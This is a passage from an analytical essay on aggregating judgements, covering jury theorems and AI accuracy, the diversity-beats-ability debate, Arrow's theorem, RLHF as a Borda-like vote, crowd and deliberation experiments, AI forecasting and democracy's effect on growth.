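| 99.9% | 6.91 | 34 |

A voter who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote toward the opposite option. On the panel of three, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two members' combined 0.81, so the expert's vote always decides the outcome.

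Suppose an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time, and 101 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time vote alongside it. The best rule is to follow the AI unless at least 62 of them disagree with it. Under this rule, the voters would correct only about 12 per cent of the AI's mistakes. With 1,001 voters, 512 would be enough to overrule it, and they would correct about 99 per cent of its mistakes. Even a very accurate AI therefore shouldn't simply replace a large public whose errors are independent.

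Most political questions are probably closer to the safety report example. If the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time however many people vote, it should carry the same weight as one voter who is right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI should always prevail.

Using these weights also requires knowing how accurate the AI is on the type of question at hand. A developer can measure its accuracy on medical diagnoses that doctors later confirm, but there is no comparable record for decisions about whether to start a war. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time should get about as much weight as four voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. Treating it as 99 per cent accurate would give it more than five times the weight it should have. A thousand copies of a model should not count as a thousand votes, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. Estlund's objection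 also still applies, because people can reasonably dispute who is competent and therefore who deserves the extra weight.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared error is the problem, bringing together people who think differently should help. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that this can matter more than choosing the most able people.

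Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver used a list of three distances. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checked the points one, four and eleven places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three checks found one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

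With distances of up to 12, a group of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while ten solvers picked at random reached 94.5. With distances of up to 20, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers tended to resemble each other, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page doubled the groups to twenty, the random group still did better, but by a smaller margin.

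They also proved that, under three assumptions, a large enough random group of solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers drawn from a still larger crowd. The assumptions are that every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, that for any other solution some solver can improve on it, and that one solver is the best. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to argue that democratic procedures are likely to make better decisions than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. An electorate contains more ways of thinking than any council, and in her view this outweighs the council's greater ability. Holman, Berger and colleagues observe in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) that theorists have typically taken the model to support democracy over rule by experts.

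The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem does not support that conclusion. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) first gives a counterexample in which two solutions have equal value and the solvers never get past them. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she argues that what remains is trivial. If there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, and by assumption all six together always succeed. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of one solver that sometimes fails, and they lose to the first group because it contains every solver. An employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, so Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

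Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributes it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she assembled groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds her point about randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, rejects that point and says the dispute shows a need for better measures of diversity.

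Singer seems right about the measure. Hong and Page's score compares lists position by position, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both solvers check the same distances and get stuck at the same points. In one of Thompson's runs, the ten best solvers together use only ten of the twenty possible distances, while the ten random solvers use nineteen. The random group can therefore escape from many points where the best group is stuck. This benefit comes from the group's diversity, regardless of how the group was picked.

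Hong and Page's results don't imply that voters will outperform experts. In one of their typical runs, the worst solver scored 84.3 alone and the best scored 87.3, so the "experts" were hardly better than anyone else. The model also assigns values to solutions at random, so skill at one problem doesn't carry over to similar problems the way a surgeon's or an engineer's does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) concludes from a replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

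The theorem is a poor model of a referendum for two further reasons. First, it can't apply to a choice between two options. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck on a wrong option, and that some other solver can always improve on it. If there is only one wrong option, every solver gets stuck there and nobody can improve on it. Second, the theorem assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it, which is plausible for engineers comparing fuel efficiency but not for citizens who disagree about euthanasia.

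Thompson's objection about clones is weaker for AI than for people, because a government that consulted ten copies of the best available model would closely resemble the group that does badly in the theorem.

### When there is no correct answer

Many political choices depend partly on what people want, so there may be no correct answer for a majority to find. Even then, a voting rule can be fair or unfair, and it can produce contradictory results.

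Suppose a panel must decide whether a company should publish a powerful model for anyone to download, sell access to it, or keep it in the laboratory. A third of the panel prefers publishing to selling and selling to keeping. Another third prefers selling, then keeping, then publishing. The last third prefers keeping it, but if anyone else is going to have it they want everyone to have it, so they rank publishing above selling. Two thirds of the panel then prefer publishing to selling, two thirds prefer selling to keeping, and two thirds prefer keeping to publishing. Whichever option the panel chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

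This cycle gives considerable power to whoever runs the meeting. A chair who wants to keep the model in the laboratory can hold the vote between publishing and selling first. Publishing wins, then loses to keeping the model. Each of the other two options would win under a different order of votes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no counting rule removes the difficulty entirely. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and that meet two modest requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should also depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

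The theorem applies to a panel of experts or a committee of AI systems as much as to a democratic vote, though people sometimes cite it as an argument against democracy. A single ruler avoids the inconsistency only by ignoring everyone else. The theorem shows that some unfairness or inconsistency is unavoidable, so choosing a rule involves deciding which defect to accept.

The difficulty is smaller when the options lie along a line, as with a limit on a system's error rate. For such thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, the middle value. Suppose five groups want maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 3 per cent and the average is 6.2. If the last group demands 100 per cent to raise the result, the average rises to 22.2 but the median stays at 3. Bachmann and colleagues would choose which measures to apply by a vote with several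 winners, so that different groups can each get a measure they care about. As far as they know, selecting the measures and their thresholds together is an unsolved problem.

### Three reviewers and one strike

Groups often have to give reasons for a decision, and majorities can also contradict themselves when they do so. Suppose three reviewers may authorise a military response only if the threat is real and the response is lawful.

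| | Is the threat real? | Is the response lawful? | Authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The panel authorises the strike if it votes on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, but forbids it if it votes on the strike directly.

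According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure is more accurate depends, roughly, on whether the members are better at judging the reasons or the conclusion. The choice also depends on which type of error matters more. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time on each question, independently, and draws the conclusion that follows from their answers. When a strike is justified, voting on the reasons authorises it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for voting on the strike itself. When the response would be lawful but the threat isn't real, voting on the reasons wrongly authorises the strike about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the direct vote. A panel that is mainly worried about killing people by mistake should therefore prefer the direct vote, though it may then have to publish a decision that its own findings contradict.

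### RLHF as an election

In effect, RLHF combines the raters' preferences by a voting rule, even though the developer never holds an election.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a moral question: a blunt answer (A), a guarded one (B) and a refusal (C). Fifty-five raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, a voting method, gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

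| | Points from 55 raters | Points from 45 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B, guarded | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C, refusal | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The guarded answer wins, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer the blunt answer to anything else.

The standard reward model gives the same result if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers. Its best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and the Borda count is a count of those wins. In this example, the fitted scores put B about half a point above A, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer B to A 63 per cent of the time, although raters actually preferred A 55 per cent of the time. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described this link between preference learning and the Borda count in 2023.

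B may be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. The more serious problem is that the winner depends on whether the refusal is included, even though hardly anyone wants it. If the developer leaves refusals out, A beats B by 55 to 45. This violates Arrow's requirement that a third option shouldn't affect the choice between two others. An engineer who decides which answers to show the raters can therefore change what the model learns, even if no rater changes their mind.

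Raters can manipulate the result too. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule with at least three possible winners, no dictator and no element of chance will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. In this example, if 36 of the 55 raters who like the blunt answer (A) pretend to prefer the refusal to the guarded answer (B), B's total falls to 109 and A wins with 110. A campaign group could do this by getting enough of its members hired as raters.

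In a majority vote between two options, someone who wants one side to win has no reason to vote insincerely, but jurors who all want the correct verdict may have one. A juror on a panel of nine might reason that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, which would mean that four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent. She might then vote to acquit even though she thinks the defendant is guilty. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all thought was guilty. According to the encyclopedia, this is probably uncommon, partly because people usually want to vote sincerely.

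Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer. Suppose the 55 raters score the blunt answer 10 and the guarded answer 9, while the other 45 score them 0 and 10. The guarded answer then has the higher average, 9.45 to 5.5. But the same 55–45 vote would result if the 55 scored the blunt answer 10 and the guarded one 0, while the 45 scored them 9 and 10. The blunt answer would then have the higher average, 9.55 to 4.5. A rule that uses only the winner of each comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

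Social choice theorists call the worst possible loss of this kind distortion. It is the highest possible ratio of the best option's average benefit to that of the option the rule picks. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied the idea to AI training in 2025 and found that RLHF can have much higher distortion than a method that looks for a policy no rival can beat in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose.

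### Measuring whether anyone was heard

A single score can hide conflicts between aims as well as between people. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers add up separate scores, a high score on one aim can hide a serious failure on another. For example, an answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and −4 for safety beats one that scores 2 on both. They would replace the sum with firm limits wherever one aim has priority. They also object that developers remove examples on which raters disagree, which removes the evidence that there was a disagreement to vote on.

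In a pilot test, Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses fully followed the approach the researchers recommend, and 27.2 per cent followed it at least partly. Because the researchers used synthetic prompts and their own standard, the figures show that the failure occurs but don't measure how often users encounter it.

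Bachmann and colleagues propose a way to test whether public input has any effect. They treat the whole AI system as a voting rule that takes a user's request and the stated preferences of everyone affected, and returns an answer. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on what to study, with preferences supplied by education authorities, parents' associations and universities. An auditor could check whether the system ever gives an answer when everyone prefers another available one, and whether a group ever gets a worse result by stating its preferences than by staying silent. Real systems are too complex to prove that these failures never happen, so the auditor would count how often they do.

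A simpler check is to compare the system's answer with the one it would have given without public input. If the people affected prefer the answer without public input, the consultation has made things worse. Auditors would also need to look at many answers over time, because a suitable university may be left off one list by chance but has a legitimate complaint if it is left off every month.

Equal treatment is not enough, because a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring them all. On this view, many current AI systems are more extreme than a dictatorship, because they don't follow the preferences of even one affected person. The tests also have a weakness, because nobody can rank every possible answer in advance. The auditor would need another model to infer what each group prefers, and that model may have learned from raters by the same Borda-like count.

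## Experiments on crowds and deliberating groups

The jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, but people talk to each other, read the same news and change their minds when they find themselves in a minority. Researchers have tested how this affects a group's accuracy, mostly with questions whose answers anyone can look up.

### When people see each other's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each good answer. Between rounds, students saw no information about the others' guesses on two questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's guesses on the other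 two.

When students saw other people's guesses, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. A mathematical identity helps to explain why. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

Suppose a parcel weighs 100 grams and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors average 1,000, and the spread of their guesses, measured as variance, is 900. After comparing notes, they guess 85 and 95. The members' average squared error falls to 125 and the spread to 25, but the group's squared error is still 100. Both guesses are closer to the truth, but the truth now lies outside their range. A minister who consulted these two people would see them in close agreement and have less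 warning that both were wrong.

So influence can help individuals even when it doesn't help the group. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier work had found that feedback, given as statistics or arguments, improved accuracy.

The Zurich data also show that the crowd's answer depends on how you calculate it. A few very large guesses can distort an ordinary average. The geometric mean reduces their effect by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, so guesses of 10 and 1,000 give 100 instead of 505.

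| Question | True answer | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |

Here the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the average on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who wants to use a crowd's estimate should therefore decide how to average the guesses before seeing them.

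### Who is at the centre

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) suspected that the effect of influence depends on who sees whose answers. They paid people recruited online up to $2.50 an answer to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. In one kind of network, each of 40 people saw the average guess of four others. In the second, a star, one person was connected to everybody and the other 39 saw only that person's guess. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

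In the networks where everyone was equally connected, the average error fell by about 11 per cent after two revisions, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, even though the spread of opinion shrank by more than 40 per cent. The error fell in 12 of 13 trials. Accuracy probably improved because people with worse guesses tended to change them more, which gave the better guesses more influence. In his dissertation of the same name, Becker (2018) reports that groups in star networks were as likely to become less accurate as more accurate, because they followed the person at the centre. He also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

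A public that gets its facts from one chatbot resembles the star, but a central influence isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the better structure depends on the first guesses. When a few people are wildly wrong, as with the Swiss assaults, their guesses distort an equal average. Giving extra weight to one person chosen at random then often helps, because that person probably didn't make one of the extreme guesses. Without such extreme guesses, equal influence works better. Almaatouq and colleagues conclude that no structure is best for every task, though a group that regularly makes similar estimates could learn from its record which one suits it.

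### Twenty people who talked

These experiments mostly let people exchange numbers but not reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested discussion at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. First, 5,180 audience members answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and took a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

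The average of the answers agreed by four groups, twenty people in all, had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 individuals' first guesses, made before any discussion. A second attempt alone can't explain this, because answers to the questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3 per cent. The researchers found the same result in a laboratory with 100 students, who said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

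Discussion made answers more alike within each group but less alike between groups, so different groups' errors could still cancel out. The benefit disappeared with only one or two groups. The average of five people's revised answers was also more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first guesses, if the five came from different groups. This suggests holding several small citizens' assemblies on a factual question, with no contact between them, instead of one large one.

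However, only 280 groups had complete data, and people answering general-knowledge questions had no reason to mislead their group. Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to questions where the group's answer is easy to judge and nobody votes strategically.

### Can ordinary people check the news?

Political facts are a harder test, since people may believe whatever suits their party. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans recruited online rated 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person saw the headline and opening of twenty articles. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to half an hour researching each article.

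All three professional fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49 per cent of the articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average of 22 lay ratings per article, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.66 with the professionals' average. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers, at a cost of about 90 cents an article for ten ratings.

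That comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was. The average of three professionals' ratings varies less at random than any one professional's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with. If a fourth professional agreed with each of the others as well as they agree with one another, her correlation with their average would be about 0.72. The crowd was therefore slightly worse than another fact-checker would probably have been, which is still impressive for people who spent 36 seconds on each rating. The crowd classified about 83 per cent of articles correctly when the professionals were unanimous and 74 per cent when they weren't.

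The study also complicates the case for epistocracy. People with more political knowledge agreed with the fact-checkers more often, but a crowd drawn only from the more knowledgeable half had no statistically significant advantage over a mixed crowd of 26. The main benefit of excluding the less knowledgeable half was that a smaller crowd could perform as well. Knowledge still matters, because a crowd with no capable members would have no accurate judgments to average.

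Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, and their participants were not a representative sample. They also point out that America's two parties are roughly equal in size, so partisan errors can cancel out. In a country with a large ethnic majority and a small minority, the same method could label a falsehood about the minority as true.

Social platforms have since given users much of this work. X launched what is now Community Notes in January 2021. A user writes a correction, which appears under the post only if users with diverse views agree that it is helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with a similar system, and TikTok followed in April. *Trust the crowd* (2026) finds that crowdsourced corrections reduce confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. *References to unbiased sources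 increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that notes are more helpful when they cite sources without a political slant.

But volunteers choose what to check, and *Trust the crowd* reports that they more often check claims from people with opposing views. Allen and colleagues assigned articles to their raters and warned that letting people choose could make a system more vulnerable to coordinated attacks. The requirement for broad agreement also works like a supermajority rule whose default is no correction, so a false claim that one side refuses to give up may stay uncorrected.

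### A weekend in Texas

Policy questions rarely have answers that a fact-checker could confirm. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measure how ordinary people's opinions change when they have time and information. The organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing material, put them in small moderated groups, let them question experts from competing sides, and survey them again.

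In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of about 800 people answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants from the two parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt more warmly towards each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some expensive programmes.

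The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes, but it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefing, the experts or meeting people from the other party. Moving closer together also doesn't make people right, since a compromise between two mistaken positions can be mistaken too. A better argument for the method is that participants had heard the other side's reasons, which makes their opinions a sounder basis for a rule than answers to a telephone survey.

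Such events are also expensive. Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which it is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them deliberate seriously all at once. A national vote achieves the first two, and a deliberative poll achieves the last two.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that might ease this trade-off, and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It takes a small group through one question in about fifteen minutes:

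1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the participants see the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
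6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements. The group ranks these and then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the system's success. An ordinary chatbot asked to summarise the group's views would skip the election, and nobody could see how the chatbot had weighed one person's views against another's.

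The study involved 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin, though the machine took seconds and the humans several minutes. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers found similar results with a representative sample of the British public. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Giving it extra weight may be a good way to treat people who would lose a vote, but someone ought to make that choice about fairness openly. The system may also serve some people badly if its reward model is inaccurate for those who write in dialect or struggle to express their views.

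The most important criticism is that people can agree on a text without making a decision. Suppose a group divided over the voting age accepts the statement "Young people deserve a stronger voice in politics, and any change should come with better civic education." Supporters and opponents of votes at 16 can both sign it, but parliament still has to put an age in the law. A statement can win approval because it leaves out the part that people disagree about. An AI rule would have a similar problem. Everyone might accept "Assistants should respect users' choices while protecting them from harm," but it wouldn't help an engineer decide what the assistant should do when someone asks about a dangerous drug.

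It would be fairer to use the machine to find out where a group actually disagrees. The group could then vote on those points, with options specific enough to follow. It would be useful for legislators to learn in fifteen minutes that, for example, everyone wants better civic education and half want the voting age lowered to 16.

### Crowds against AI forecasters

Forecasting lets researchers compare people and AI directly, because nobody knows the answers in advance and the answers can be checked later. A common method scores each forecast by the square of its error. If you give an event an 80 per cent chance, your score is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so confident forecasts that turn out wrong do badly.

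In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. It projected that AI could surpass its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had already matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

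This is strong evidence that AI can outperform most people at a task that matters to governments, but weaker evidence that it can outperform a crowd. A league table ranks individual entrants and doesn't show how well their combined forecast would have done, and one season has so few questions that luck could affect the order. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The writer thinks AI's main advantage is thoroughness. For example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

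The best forecasting systems also use the wisdom of crowds. Hindustan Times reports that some have language models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so many human entries also rely partly on AI.

Most political decisions need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another occurs. A legislator deciding whether to license AI developers, for example, needs to know what would happen with and without the law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts its author consulted thought AI was improving on these questions but still behind the top superforecasters.

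Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Legislatures may pass licensing laws after a run of accidents, so a forecaster could correctly expect more accidents in places with such laws, even though the laws prevent some. A legislator who took this as evidence against licensing would make a serious mistake. The forecast also doesn't determine how many accidents a new medicine is worth, and this is the question the public has the strongest claim to decide.

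### Stakes, deadlines and opponents

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. No one's freedom depended on the Zurich group's estimates of the murder rate, and the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000. Larger rewards wouldn't necessarily make groups wiser, because people who stand to gain personally may copy others when the group needs their independent judgement (*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, 2019). AI forecasters, by contrast, have risked real money. FutureSearch, the company behind the fifth-placed entry, had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio in a prediction market. A Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was one of the best returns in the market's history, so it is a poor guide to what such systems usually achieve.

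Speed is a separate problem. The Buenos Aires groups needed only a minute, but they were estimating numerical answers to general-knowledge questions. America in One Room took a weekend after months of preparation. When American transplant authorities consulted patients, doctors and the public on a new formula for allocating kidneys, a decision on which lives depended, the process took at least a decade. These cases don't show how a citizens' assembly would perform with six hours to decide whether to shut down a malfunctioning AI system. For emergencies, the public would have to set the rules beforehand and review the decision afterwards.

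These studies also lacked an organised opponent. The Habermas Machine's participants had no obvious reason to misstate their opinions, whereas a lobby group could coach its members to write whatever would move the drafts towards its position. Inviting raters at random, as Allen and colleagues recommend, makes it harder to fill a crowd with supporters but doesn't stop a campaign from misleading the people invited. Researchers could test this by paying a few members of each group to steer it towards a wrong answer, then measuring how often the others notice.

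## Democracies and autocracies compared: growth and health

The records of democracies and autocracies are a useful check on results from small groups, whose participants did not have to run a country. Governments face high stakes, tight deadlines and organised opponents. Economists have mostly compared democracies and autocracies by income per person, and more recently by life expectancy.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

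*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) reports that from 1960 to 2010, average income per person was $8,149 a year in democracies and $2,074 in other countries. Child mortality was 33 per thousand births in democracies and 77 elsewhere. These gaps don't show that democracy made people richer or healthier, because prosperity may help democracy survive, and a country's history may have produced both. A better approach is to compare each country before and after a change of regime.

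But countries tend to democratise just after their economies have shrunk. Suppose a crisis cuts income from 100 to 90, the dictator falls, and income returns to 100 as it would have done anyway. In a simple before-and-after comparison, democracy would appear to have raised income by 11 per cent. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) warns about this mistake. Comparing a new democracy's first poor years with the boom before the crisis can lead to the opposite mistake, understating democracy's effect on growth.

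Researchers also disagree about which countries are democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has called Samoa "free" since 1989, while two academic datasets class it as nondemocratic. Argentina held elections in 1973 and had a military coup in 1976. Some researchers ignore this brief democratic period and count only the lasting return to democracy in 1983. This builds hindsight into the measure, since a new democracy may last because its economy does well.

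Acemoglu and colleagues count a country as democratic when Freedom House rates it at least partly free and Polity, an academic index of political institutions, gives it a score above zero. They fill gaps from other datasets and include changes that didn't last, which gives them 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. The standard is low enough that Bangladesh, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal all counted as democracies in 2010, despite corruption and weak administration. The results therefore describe ordinary electoral democracy rather than an ideal version of it.

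### How a gain of one per cent becomes twenty

The main analysis covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and predicts each country's income in each year:

log income = β × democracy + effect of income in the last four years + country constant + year constant + error

The model codes democracy as 1 and autocracy as 0. A constant for each country removes permanent differences such as geography, and a constant for each year removes worldwide booms and slumps. The model also includes income from the previous four years, which deals with the crisis problem by comparing a new democracy with countries that had a similar slump and stayed autocratic.

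Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democracy raises income by 0.787 per cent in the first year. Each year after that, about 96.3 per cent of the accumulated gain persists and democracy adds another 0.787 per cent. The gains eventually add up to 0.787/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent, most of it within 25 to 30 years. The standard error is 7.2 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 35 per cent.

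The long-run gain depends heavily on the carry-over rate. The same first-year effect would produce a long-run gain of 16 per cent if 95 per cent of each gain carried over, and 39 per cent if 98 per cent did.

A second method, which doesn't assume a fixed carry-over rate, gives extra weight to autocracies whose recent income made a transition look likely. VoxEU's *Democracy causes economic development* describes this as comparing democratisations with "almost democratisations". The two groups have similar income paths before the transition. The democratisers are only about 3 per cent richer five to nine years afterwards, a gain voters would hardly notice, but 24 per cent richer after 20 to 24 years.

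Both methods could still miss something that changes over time, such as a growing middle class, which might bring down a dictator and also make the country richer. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues use the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s and eastern Europe after 1989. For each country, they calculate the share of democracies among the other countries in its region that started with the same kind of regime. They then use only the part of a country's political change that its neighbours' changes predict, since one country's middle class is unlikely to cause a regional wave.

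This method works only if democratisation in nearby countries affects a country's income solely by influencing whether that country democratises too. The fall of the Soviet Union plainly affected incomes in other ways, since it disrupted trade and production across the region. The estimates stay positive when the researchers allow for the Soviet collapse, regional trade and unrest. But with four years of waves as the predictor, the long-run gain is 31.5 per cent with a standard error of 17.4, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 66. The waves give some support to the claim that democracy raises income, but very little information about how much.

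### Why newer estimates are smaller

Earlier researchers often found that democracy had no effect on growth. The economist Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that more political rights had no effect, and John Gerring and colleagues called the net effect "negative or null" in a 2005 review. Acemoglu and colleagues think the slump before democratisation explains much of the disagreement. Studies of income levels that did not account for the slump generally found no effect, while studies of growth rates tended to find a positive one.

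*Does democracy cause growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) combined 2,047 statistical models from 188 studies. It found that democracy had a positive effect on growth, which publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, couldn't explain. The effect was about a third as large as that of human capital, meaning people's education and skills. It also varied between regions and decades, so the average may describe few countries. Many of the studies use similar methods and overlapping data, so they may share errors that combining them doesn't remove.

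One such shared assumption is that every country benefits equally from worldwide technological progress. If that is false, a country that is good at adopting new technology could democratise and then grow quickly, and the model would count that growth as an effect of democracy. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) relaxed the assumption using the data from *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, limited to the 148 countries with at least 24 years of figures. The original method still gave a long-run gain of about 21 per cent, but the methods that relaxed the assumption gave 4 to 6 per cent.

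| What may differ between countries | First-year gain | Share of the gap closed each year | Long-run gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting level (original method) | 0.77% | 3.6% | 21.5% | 7 to 36% |
| Also the response to world progress | 0.95% | 16.4% | 5.8% | −1 to 13% |
| Also the speed of adjustment | 1.29% | 21.8% | 5.9% | 0 to 12% |
| Also the effect of democracy (73 countries whose regime changed) | 1.50% | 34.8% | 4.3% | −2 to 10% |

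The first-year income gain from democracy is no smaller in the new estimates, but the gains level off sooner. In the original model, income closes only 3.6 per cent of the gap to its new long-run path each year, so small gains add up for decades. In the newer models, it closes most of that gap within several years.

The second method in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* suggests slow accumulation, because the gap it measures is still widening after fifteen years. But it also assumes that countries with the same recent income history would otherwise have followed the same path, and Pesaran and Smith doubt a similar assumption. Markus Eberhardt, an economist at the University of Nottingham, also allows for different responses to common shocks and reports that his findings hold under large changes to the sample. His long-run estimate is about 10 per cent.

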